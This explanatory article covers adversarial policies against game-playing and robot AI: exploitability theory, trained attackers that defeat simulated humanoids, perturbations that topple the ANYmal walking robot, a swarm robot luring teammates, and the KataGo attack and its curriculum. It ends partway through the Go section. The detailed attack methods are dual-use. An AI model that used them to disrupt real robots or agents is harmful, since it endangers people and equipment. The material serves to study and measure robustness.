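# Can human opponents learn to exploit robots that outplay them?

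## What it means for a strong policy to be exploitable

In the study of game-playing machines, an exploit is a repeatable way of playing that beats one particular opponent far more often than the player's general skill would predict. The best-known example is from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human. The attacker won over 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. Robots now play people at table tennis, in drone races and in chasing games on small indoor fields, and many of them run on the same general kind of learned software as KataGo. Can people find similar exploits by playing these robots repeatedly and looking for flaws?

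A robot's average strength doesn't show whether an opponent who has studied it can exploit it, because a rating or win rate only summarises results against the opponents it happened to face. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) complains that many celebrated game-playing systems earned their reputations against fixed programs, average players, or experts who met them only a few times. A real opponent can be an adaptive opponent, one who watches how the agent responds, changes strategy and targets its weaknesses.

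A poker program's average results against other programs don't show how badly it can do in the worst case. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined leading entrants to the annual computer poker competition. In matches with one another, the top three programs of 2016 were separated by less than 0.024 of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Yet a fairly crude counter-strategy won several big blinds per hand from every program they tested, while a player who simply folds every hand loses only 0.75 of a big blind.

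### Policies, self-play and the value of a game

A policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For a chess program, the observation is a position and the output is a move. For a four-legged robot, the observations are positions, speeds and tilt, and the output is a set of commands sent to the leg joints many times a second. An embodied policy controls a body, real or simulated, with mass, delay and noise.

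Engineers usually produce such policies by reinforcement learning. They define a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent tries different actions, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards those that brought more reward. The designers specify the outcome they want and leave the method to the training. This is a large part of why the policy can play so well, and also why nobody can find its weaknesses by reading a design document.

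Self-play gives an agent an opponent by training it against current or past copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other side learns to beat it, and then the roles swap. The opponent improves along with the learner, so no human teacher has to keep up with it.

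In game theory, a two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Under standard conditions, one player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average score whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that holds them to that score. This score is the value of the game, and it is zero when both players have the same options and roles. A pair of strategies that provide these guarantees is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one given, fixed opponent, and it may do terribly against everybody else.

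Exploitability puts these together. Write u(b, π) for the average score of an opponent who plays strategy b against the policy π, and v for the value of the game to that opponent. Then

exploitability of π = (the highest u(b, π) that any b achieves) − v

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses the same gap, averaged over the two player positions. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. A superhuman policy is better than the best humans in ordinary play, but its exploitability can be high or low.

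### Rock-paper-scissors, with numbers

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against a field of opponents who play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, a player who always plays rock wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, gaining 0.4 per round. Always-rock is an excellent policy judged by average results, but it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper. Its exploitability is therefore 1, the highest the game allows.

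Most real weaknesses are milder. Suppose a policy plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock (+0.4), draws with paper and loses to scissors (−0.3), so they gain 0.1 per round on average. Always playing rock or scissors does worse, as the table shows.

| Policy | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
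| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 40% rock, 30% paper, 30% scissors | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gain of 0.1 per round adds up over many rounds, but it is hard to detect. Single rounds vary so much that a player would need roughly 280 of them before the average gain was two standard errors above zero. An exploit of this size would go unnoticed in a best-of-seven match.

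The bottom row is odd, as Timbers and colleagues point out in a footnote. The equal mix is the equilibrium strategy, yet it only draws on average against always-rock, which is about as easy to punish as a strategy can be. Being safe from exploitation is different from being good at exploiting others. A player who shifts towards paper to punish always-rock leaves the equal mix and becomes exploitable by scissors.

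### Why self-play leaves holes

In self-play on rock-paper-scissors where each agent always plays the same move, the first agent might play rock. A learner trained to beat it plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the series makes no overall progress.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to self-play's assumption that a version which beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, and one number per player, such as a chess rating, predicts who wins. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents come with losses against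 others. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part. On the cyclic part it can cycle without improving, overfitting to the current opponent and forgetting how to beat old ones. They also warn that a player who looks simply inferior may belong to a cycle that the testers have only partly seen, just as rock looks inferior to someone who has seen only rock and paper. This warning applies to any finite set of test matches.

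Idealised versions of self-play do converge to an equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, which stops the chase in rock-paper-scissors. Policies trained for large games still have exploitable weaknesses because running the idealised version would take too much computation.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives the makers of a very strong agent a reason to worry less about cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that cycles are widespread and that Go contains one at least 2^1000 strategies long. Their proof uses the fact that Go players can pass each other at least 1,000 bits of information through their moves before the result is certain. That is enough for strategies to recognise one another and then win or deliberately lose as the cycle requires. But these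 strategies are silly and weak. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that cycles become rarer towards the top of the skill range, so that among the strongest players the better one nearly always wins. They compare this shape to a spinning top, which is wide in the middle and narrow at the tip.

The attack on KataGo is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. The hypothesis may still describe games between generally strong players fairly well, but it gives little assurance that a strong policy will beat an opponent who isn't trying to be generally strong.

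Self-play has another gap, which would exist even without cycles. The agent practises only in situations that it and its copies reach, and as they improve they stop reaching strange ones. Timbers and colleagues found what looks like an example when they attacked their own replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program, at Go. Their attacker led the replica to almost full boards where it predicted a win, passed, and lost when the score was counted. Their best guess is that the replica had met such boards only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten how they end. They note that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the replica the win, so this exploit depended on how computer Go is scored.

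In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) found similar weaknesses in TiZero, an agent whose developers had described it as having mastered an eleven-a-side football video game. His program grouped starting set-ups into 160 cells by the ball's position on the pitch, then kept altering them to find those in which TiZero did much worse than some other available policy. It found many, some of which exposed tactical errors around offside. However, the program could place the players and ball anywhere, while an opponent in a match would have to create the same situations through play, which may be much harder.

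### Measuring exploitability by training an attacker

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game. This is barely possible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers therefore train an approximate best response. They freeze the policy under attack, called the victim, so that it becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and standard reinforcement learning applies. The attacker's average score minus the value of the game estimates the victim's exploitability.

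The estimate is a lower bound. In poker, Lisý and Bowling explain, the attacker plays a legal strategy, so it cannot win more on average than the best legal strategy would. The true figure may be higher, and sometimes it is much higher. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained attacker on trivial poker policies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. It recovered 99% of the true figure against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls, even though that policy is easy to exploit. Lisý and Bowling's simpler method recovered 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. How much a search finds depends on how well the method suits the victim, and nobody knows that in advance when the victim is a large neural network.

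A failed search is even harder to interpret. At chess, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat an early checkpoint of their AlphaZero replica but found no exploit against later ones. They do not take this as evidence that the later checkpoints were sound. They think that the attacker never won a game against those checkpoints, so it had no successes to learn from, and that the replica's raw network was weak enough to lose to the lowest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. How strongly a failed search suggests that no exploit exists depends on how thorough and clever the search was.

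The same caution applies to trends. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that attackers trained against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, earned about 1.0 per round against an early version and steadily less against later ones. Solly probably did become harder to exploit, but these results show only what one type of attacker could achieve. A better attacker's earnings might have fallen less.

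Exploitability also has a defect as a measure in games without chance or hidden information. A strong chess program that always loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on move one, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues sensibly suggest also considering how much training the attacker needed, which becomes the main issue when the opponents are human.

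### What a body changes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the definition to robots in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In their game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The exploitability formula is unchanged, but a robot can now lose in more ways. An opponent can beat a faster robot by changing direction sharply, if that makes the robot fall. One of the policies they tested ran off the field while turning, and another fell while chasing a person. Even their best policy broke a safety rule in about one simulated game in ten.

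One study measured each policy's exploitability by its result against the strongest opponent in a fixed pool of nine training methods. That opponent's net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) was 0.11 against the study's best policy and 0.54 to 0.75 against the others. These results are informative for comparing methods, but they give only a weak bound on exploitability. No member of the pool had trained specifically to beat the policy under test, so a dedicated attacker might do much better than 0.11.

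Besides falls and collisions, robots have other weaknesses that board-game programs lack. Motors have top speeds and heat up, arms have a limited reach, cameras lose sight of things, and every command takes effect a little late. Robots also face the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator a policy was trained in and the physical world. Floors grip differently, rubber wears, and a real ball spins in ways that the simulated one did not. An opponent may be able to keep the play in situations that the simulator got wrong, where the policy's training doesn't match reality. A robot that learned by self-play has also trained against simulated robots, which move differently from people, so a human opponent may be unfamiliar to it from the start.

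The need for physical skill also protects a robot. A table tennis player who knows the winning serve still has to hit it, whereas a Go player who knows the winning move can simply play it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain serve wins 90% of points against a robot when it lands in the right spot and 20% when it is misplaced, and that the player's ordinary game wins 40%. A player who hits the spot one time in five wins 34% of points with the serve, which is worse than playing normally. The serve breaks even at 29% accuracy and wins half the points only at about 43%. The robot's weakness is the same in all three cases. Noise in the robot and its surroundings also makes exploits less reliable. A winning line against a deterministic chess program works every time, but a physical rally never repeats exactly, so the same stroke does not always draw the same reply.

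So a body adds weaknesses but makes those that take precision harder to exploit. Which effect is larger depends on the machine and the sport, and there is no general theoretical answer. The exploits that still work will probably be those with a wide margin for error, such as taking advantage of a slow turn, a blind side, or a type of spin that the robot misreads.

Few physical agents are superhuman overall, though racing drones and Sony's table tennis robot Ace are candidates. Most robots that play people lose to good players, and a strong player who simply outplays a mediocre robot has not exploited it. The value of the game can't be used to distinguish exploitation from ordinary defeat, because a person and a robot have different bodies and the value of a game between them is usually unknown. A better test is to look for the kind of cycle that Wang and colleagues require of an attack in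 Go, in which the tactic beats the robot but does badly against other opponents whom the robot can beat.

### Four questions to keep apart

Whether a robot can be exploited involves at least four separate questions: whether an exploit exists, whether a person can find it in the play allowed, whether a person can carry it out, and whether it still works after the makers' repairs.

The existence of a weakness is the easiest claim to establish, because a single human or machine that reliably beats the policy proves it. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute. Nobody has computed perfect play for large games, so any policy for one almost certainly has some weakness, and the interesting question is how large it is.

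Finding the exploit depends on access to the victim. A machine attacker with a copy of the victim can play millions of games, while a person at a public demonstration may get one. Rock-paper-scissors experiments suggest what people can manage with a moderate number of tries. Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had 40 people play blocks of 90 rounds against a program that followed a fixed rule 70% of the time: after rock it played scissors, after scissors paper, and after paper rock. Participants won 49% of rounds and lost 24%, compared with about a third each against a program without a pattern. Their average net gain was roughly 0.26 per round, a little over a third of the 0.7 or so that a perfect exploiter would have made.

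People do worse when the pattern is subtler. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* models games that Brockbank and Vul (2024) collected for *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*. People readily exploited simple habits, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled with rules that depended on longer sequences. A robot's habits may be simpler than the ones in these games or far more obscure. A machine can also discover an exploit using a copy of the victim, and a person can then learn it from the records, as happened in Go.

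Carrying out an exploit is trivial in rock-paper-scissors, but in sport it may be the only hard part. Evidence that people can do it has to come from people playing against the physical robot. Simulating an attacker with perfect timing can prove that a weakness exists, but not that any human can move well enough to exploit it.

Repairs matter because most of these policies stay fixed only until their developers choose to retrain them. Once an exploit is known, engineers can train the agent further on the situations that beat it, and the old attack will usually stop working. That the old attack fails is weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone. A fair test lets a new attacker, or the same one with more time, search for a variation that gets past the repair.

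## Attacks trained by machine against simulated and real robot bodies

Adam Gleave, who later helped to attack KataGo, first tried the idea on robots in a physics simulator. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) created opponents that were each trained only to beat one particular robot. These opponents beat most of their victims, in two of the games while lying contorted on the ground. The victims look modest today, but later attacks on embodied policies have mostly built on the study's method.

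### The humanoid games

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced both the games and the victims. Its simulated robots competed in simple contests and learned through self-play to run, block, tackle, kick and fool their opponents. Gleave's team attacked the finished policies that Bansal and colleagues had released. Gleave told Filan (2020) in an interview that using existing policies meant nobody could suspect his team of having trained weak victims.

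In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers compete in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. These three games use humanoid bodies, and a fourth, Sumo Ants, is a wrestling game with four-legged bodies. Each policy receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints.

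In the original sumo game, a match was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed this one rule to count as a loss for the wrestler that fell, so an attacker could win without any contact.

The attacker then took the opponent's place against a frozen victim. In the full game, the next state depends on the current state s and on both players' actions, which can be written T(s, a, b), where a is the attacker's action and b the victim's. Once the victim is frozen, b simply comes from its fixed policy, and the attacker faces

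T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the victim's policy in state s.

The attacker could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to the victim's network. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

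In slides about the study, Gleave and colleagues give the win rates against the median victim in each humanoid game:

| Game | Ordinary opponent wins | Trained attacker wins | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | Lies contorted on the ground and never touches the runner |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | Lies contorted in front of the goal and makes no attempt to save |
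| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | Kneels in the middle of the arena |

You Shall Not Pass is by far the most impressive of these results. In Kick and Defend, the ordinary goalkeeper already won four games in five, and even a goalkeeper that lay limp or moved at random won between 30% and 50%, because the kicker often failed on its own. In Sumo Humans, the attacker did worse than an ordinary wrestler against the median victim. It did very well against one of the three victims, which fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against the other two.

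The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's role. Gleave told Filan that his team had focused on attacking goalkeepers because they seemed to work a little better in early experiments. He suspected that an attacking kicker would be harder to train. A goalkeeper wins by default if the kicker never kicks the ball, while a kicker would have to make the goalkeeper malfunction and then get up and score. People playing robots often face the harder task because they also have to score.

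### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the attackers had simply found an ugly but effective way to block. They blinded the victims by replacing the opponent's joint positions in each victim's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They left both the victims' and the attackers' policies unchanged.

In You Shall Not Pass, blinding the runner to its opponent's position cut its win rate against the ordinary blocker from 52% to 22%, but raised its win rate against the attacker from 14% to 99%. A blocker that physically gets in the way should stop a blind runner at least as well as a sighted one, so the attacker must have been winning by influencing what the runner saw.

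The four results also form a cycle. The attacker beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, which beats the blinded runner, which beats the attacker. A generally better blocker would not lose 99% of its games to a runner that an ordinary blocker usually stops, so the attacker's wins over the sighted runner count as an exploit by the test that Wang and colleagues apply in Go.

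The attacker had found particular movements to which this runner responded badly, and odd behavior alone was not enough to beat it. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. Gleave told Filan that random flailing looks much like the attack to a human observer but doesn't have the same effect.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victims' activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its output, during games against ordinary opponents. They fitted a statistical model to these and used it to measure how unusual the victims' activations were against other opponents. The attackers produced the least probable activations, which fits the idea that they push the victim into situations its training didn't prepare it for. But random movement produced activations almost as improbable and won far less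 often, so unusual activations can't be the whole explanation. In Sumo Humans, some ordinary opponents also produced activations about as improbable as random movement did.

The blinding result is less secure outside You Shall Not Pass, since the only clean demonstration comes from that game and one victim. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by the Safe RL Team, repeated the experiments and found the same recovery there, with the blinded runner winning over 99% of the time against the attacker. In the other games, the team's blinded victims played badly against nearly everyone. The team attributes this to how it blinded them. In those games the victim receives its opponent's position relative to its own, so freezing that value makes the opponent appear to move with the victim. The team believes the original study corrected for the victim's movement, and chose not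 to do so itself. If the team is right, its blinded victims were receiving misleading positions, and their poor play is little evidence about whether the attackers work by confusing their victims.

The attack itself replicated better. The Safe RL Team's attackers won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and up to 81% in Kick and Defend. Their sumo results varied even more than the original ones, with win rates of 70%, 12% and 36% against the three humanoid wrestlers.

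### How much of the opponent the victim sees

If an attacker wins by influencing what the victim observes, it should do better when it controls more of those observations. Gleave and colleagues compared the two sumo games. A humanoid wrestler's position contributes 24 numbers to its opponent's observations, and an ant's contributes 15. The attackers won much less often with ants, and in the Safe RL Team's replication, attackers failed against all four ant victims.

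One plausible reason is that the number of possible postures grows very quickly with the number of joints. Self-play covers only a small part of them, so more joints leave more postures that the victim has never seen. The result also contradicts the usual assumption that more information helps. A trained network may react to useless observations that an ideal reasoner could ignore, so a victim that sees more of its opponent gives that opponent more ways to influence it.

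The comparison is weak evidence for this, however, because ants are also harder to topple than humanoids, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan. They have four legs and a low centre of mass. A humanoid has to balance constantly, so one bad command can end the bout. Filan suggested having a humanoid wrestle an ant as a control, which would change what the victim sees while keeping its body the same. Gleave's team had not tried this because the released policies did not include that match.

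Gleave suspected that the attack would be hard to pull off in simple simulations where each agent appears only as a point with two coordinates. A real robot that tracks a person as a moving point may therefore be harder to confuse through posture than one that tracks the person's arms and legs. It could still lose to a clever change of direction.

A person would struggle to find or perform the humanoid attacks. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that they would be hard to discover by hand because the attackers don't look like challenging opponents. Someone who copied the general appearance of the attack, by falling over and thrashing about, would probably do no better than the random opponent did. The victims were also far from superhuman. Gleave told Filan that they were "not about to win the World Cup", although the paper calls them state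 of the art.

He was also sympathetic towards the victims. He said that if someone could wipe his memory after each game of chess and play him again and again, they would probably find a move that made him do something incredibly stupid. The attackers had the same advantage over the frozen victims for 20 million time steps. Retraining the victims helped only partly, because new attackers beat the retrained runner by tripping it up.

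### Better attackers, and attackers on the sidelines

The original attackers learned only from winning and losing. Some later methods rewarded attackers for changing the victim's actions as much as possible, but a large change doesn't necessarily harm the victim. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write a reward suited to each victim. One model writes several reward functions, and the system briefly trains an attacker with each. A second model compares the results and picks the best function, which the first model then tries to improve.

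The attacker next concentrates on critical states, the moments when a mistake harms the victim most. Jiang and colleagues find them by training a separate policy that replaces the victim's action with a random one at a limited number of moments, and looking for where this does the most damage. At these moments, the attacker earns extra reward for causing large changes in the victim's actions through small changes in its observations. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods achieved.

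Part of the gain may come from ordinary skill, though. In sumo, the language model's rewards include a penalty for tilting and a bonus for destabilising the opponent, both of which encourage good wrestling against any opponent. The attacker may therefore be better at wrestling as well as at exploiting the victim. A higher win rate alone can't separate the two, but blinding the victim could. The attacker also sees the victim's observations, which a human opponent would have to guess.

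In all these games, the attacker is the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked whether a bystander could also attack the victim. Their attackers are neutral agents that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task. The researchers tested them in battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator, where the attackers could influence the victims only through their own behaviour.

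A bystander has no score of its own to maximise, and it can't see the victim's reward. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded it for two visible signs of failure: damage to the victim and delay to its task. Since a bystander sees only part of the scene, they also trained a network with a memory to estimate the reward from what the bystander had seen so far. The attacks cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at an intersection. They were more effective when there were more attackers or when the victims had harder tasks.

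These effects are large, but they don't show that the bystanders worked by confusing the victim. The attackers were rewarded for causing delay, and a slow car delays the one behind it however well that one drives. The experiments do show that a victim can be vulnerable to agents its designers never thought of as opponents. A robot that performs in public encounters many such agents, including spectators and referees.

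### Attacks on a real walking robot

In simulation, attackers know every joint position exactly, and their victims never slip on a wet floor. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a machine-trained attack in the laboratory on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs roughly as much as a person. One of the two policies they attacked was a state-of-the-art walking controller that seldom failed in practice and had been used on a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in caves and tunnels.

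Their attacker could interfere with the robot in up to three ways. It could change the speed and turning commands the robot was trying to follow, add errors to the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading, and apply forces to its feet. Shi and colleagues limited the commands to half a metre per second in each direction, the orientation errors to 3 degrees and the forces to 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. They also limited how fast each could change, because unrestricted attackers tended to flip between extremes, which real sensor errors don't do.

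The attacker's goal was to make the robot fall. It lost a point for every moment the robot stayed up, and it earned smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. An attacker trained only to minimise the robot's usual reward learned to make it follow its speed commands badly, but never made it fall.

On the real robot, the attacker controlled only the commands and the orientation readings, because the team could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. This was enough to destabilise the robot on flat ground, and the team halted the test just before it fell. When they limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the attack failed in simulation and in reality. The robot's actual orientation errors reached almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the size of the attack's errors was realistic, though errors would rarely occur in such a damaging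 order by chance.

This is good evidence that a weakness found in simulation can exist in the physical robot. It does little to show that a human opponent could exploit the weakness, because an opponent can't change the robot's commands or its sense of which way is up. Of the three kinds of interference, the force on the feet is the closest to what an opponent could do. In simulation, none of the three alone toppled the robot with this controller, but every combination of two or more did. However, the force was 15 newtons, which is a very gentle push, and a person could push much harder.

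Pushes alone did work against the other policy, a much simpler controller that walked with no cameras or other way to sense the terrain. In simulation, a learned sequence of pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis made the robot fall every time. Shi and colleagues also ran four standard tests with random pushes in the same range, including some at maximum force, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. The timing and direction of the pushes evidently mattered far more than their strength.

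### A hundred people with joysticks

Shi and colleagues then tested whether people could find the weakness, by having 100 volunteers with a background in robotics attack the simpler controller in simulation. Each volunteer could use joysticks to push the robot's body and change its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, they had five minutes to make the robot fall, and only three succeeded.

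The team also trained an attacker under limits similar to the volunteers'. It could change its output only five times a second, because people can't move a joystick much faster, and it had no information about the robot's joints. It toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average, while the three successful volunteers took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

Even though the robot in this contest had no special protection against pushes, the success rate was only 3%, which suggests that people find it hard to discover this kind of weakness quickly. However, five minutes is very little practice, and the machine attacker had a whole training run. The handicapped attacker's success shows that toppling this robot doesn't require inhumanly fast hands, though it may still require inhumanly good timing.

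The volunteers had to find their own attacks. If Shi and colleagues had first shown half of them a replay of the learned attack, they could have tested whether people can carry out an exploit they cannot find themselves.

### One bad robot in a swarm

An attacker that controls only its own body is a closer match for a human opponent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tested one in a group of ten e-puck2 robots, which are small wheeled research robots. The group started at scattered positions in an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. The attacker, one of the ten, couldn't tamper with the others' sensors or networks, and during the test it could use only its own observations. The researchers trained the attack in simulation, then ran it on the real robot without further training. They believed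 this was the first test of an adversarial policy in the physical world.

Attacking several robots poses a problem that attacking one doesn't, because the robots all respond to one another. Influence is often measured by mutual information, here the uncertainty about a victim's next action minus the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. An attacker can raise this score without influencing anyone, by acting in ways that reveal what the victim was about to do anyway. Li and colleagues removed the part of the measure that rewards this.

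They then directed this influence toward harmful actions. During training, a second learning agent picked a target action for each victim, aiming to do the group the most harm over time. The attacker's reward was r + λI, where r measured how far apart the robots were, I measured how close the victims' predicted actions came to their targets, and λ set the weight of I relative to r.

Li and colleagues ran their attack and four earlier ones, including the method of Gleave and colleagues, ten times each on the real robots. With the earlier methods, the attacker drove off by itself and the other robots gathered as usual. With the new attack, it lured a victim away from the group to gather with it. The new attack also scored significantly higher than the earlier ones, but the luring is better evidence than the score, which counted the attacker's own distance from the group and so could rise when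 the attacker just drove away.

The researchers therefore showed that one real robot can mislead another through its movements alone. But the victims were easy targets in some ways, because they had been trained to gather with their teammates and the attacker was officially a teammate. A robot trained in a competitive game, by contrast, has met opponents that were trying to beat it. The attack also fooled a victim without stopping the rest of the group from gathering.

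Neither hardware study tested a person who had learned a machine-found exploit. Shi and colleagues came closest when they tested their retrained walking controller by having an operator disturb the real robot while the learned attack was running. The robot stayed upright, but the operator was improvising. In Go, a person has used this kind of attack successfully. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes the record of a game in which Kellin Pelrine beats a version of KataGo with it.

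The swarm attack would probably be the easiest of these to teach. A person with a remote control could watch recordings of the attacking robot, learn where it drives and when, and try to lure a victim in the same way. The contortions that made the simulated runner fall would be far harder to copy, because they depend on the positions of many joints at once and a rough imitation has no effect on the victim.

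## The attack on superhuman Go programs

In Go, unlike in the robot studies, a person studied an attack that a machine had found, learned to play it, and used it to beat programs that the best professionals can't beat in ordinary play.

### Groups, liberties and rings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that securely encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Stones that can't avoid capture are called dead, even while they are still on the board. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins, after White gets a small bonus for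 moving second.

A cyclic group is a group of stones connected in a ring, usually with some enemy stones inside. Like any other group, it is captured if the opponent fills its liberties. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in the comments on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand.

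### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, adding one position to a growing tree at each step, called a visit. When KataGo is to move in position x, the search follows the move that leads to the position c with the highest value of

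V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over c and everything explored beyond it, and P(c) is the probability the network gives to the move to c. N(x) and N(c) count the positions explored from x and from c onwards. The second term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely explored, and the constant α sets the weight of this term. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When no visits are left, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

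Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human from about 128 visits per move. Their estimate chains together results between different programs, so it assumes that strength is transitive, which is somewhat at odds with a study of weaker players beating stronger ones. More direct evidence comes from ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals and lost to an early version of KataGo.

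The search can extend only a limited number of moves ahead, and it relies on the network's estimate of the position at the end of each line. If that estimate is wrong for a whole class of positions, the search corrects the mistake only when it extends far enough to reach the capture.

### Training the attacker

The attacker could make only legal moves, but during training it could give a copy of KataGo any position and read the network's output. It couldn't see the network's numerical weights, which stayed fixed throughout. Anyone can get this kind of access, because KataGo is free to download.

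Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method to train an attacker. The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. It started as a random network, much smaller than the strongest KataGo network. This encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly better Go player.

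The researchers also changed the attacker's search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network. The new search used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns and the attacker's network for the attacker's. This method assumes that KataGo plays without searching, so it underestimates KataGo when it does search. A second version ran a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, but this multiplied the computation required by the number of visits KataGo used. The main results come from the first version.

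An untrained network loses every game to a champion and learns little from the losses, so the researchers trained the attacker with a curriculum. It began against an early, weak KataGo network with no search and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games. After eleven networks it had reached the strongest, and the researchers then raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. At each of these steps, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

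Training the attacker took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of KataGo's total of at least 15,881 days. The attacker played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but many of them took a lot of computing because KataGo searched deeply. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

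### The pass attack and the argument over rules

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the researchers' first attack, which was much less impressive. The attacker took one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, placed a few hopeless stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passed, which ended the game.

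The match used Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go, in which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The attacker's few hopeless stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, and the attacker won with the points from its corner. Two human players would have agreed that those stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily.

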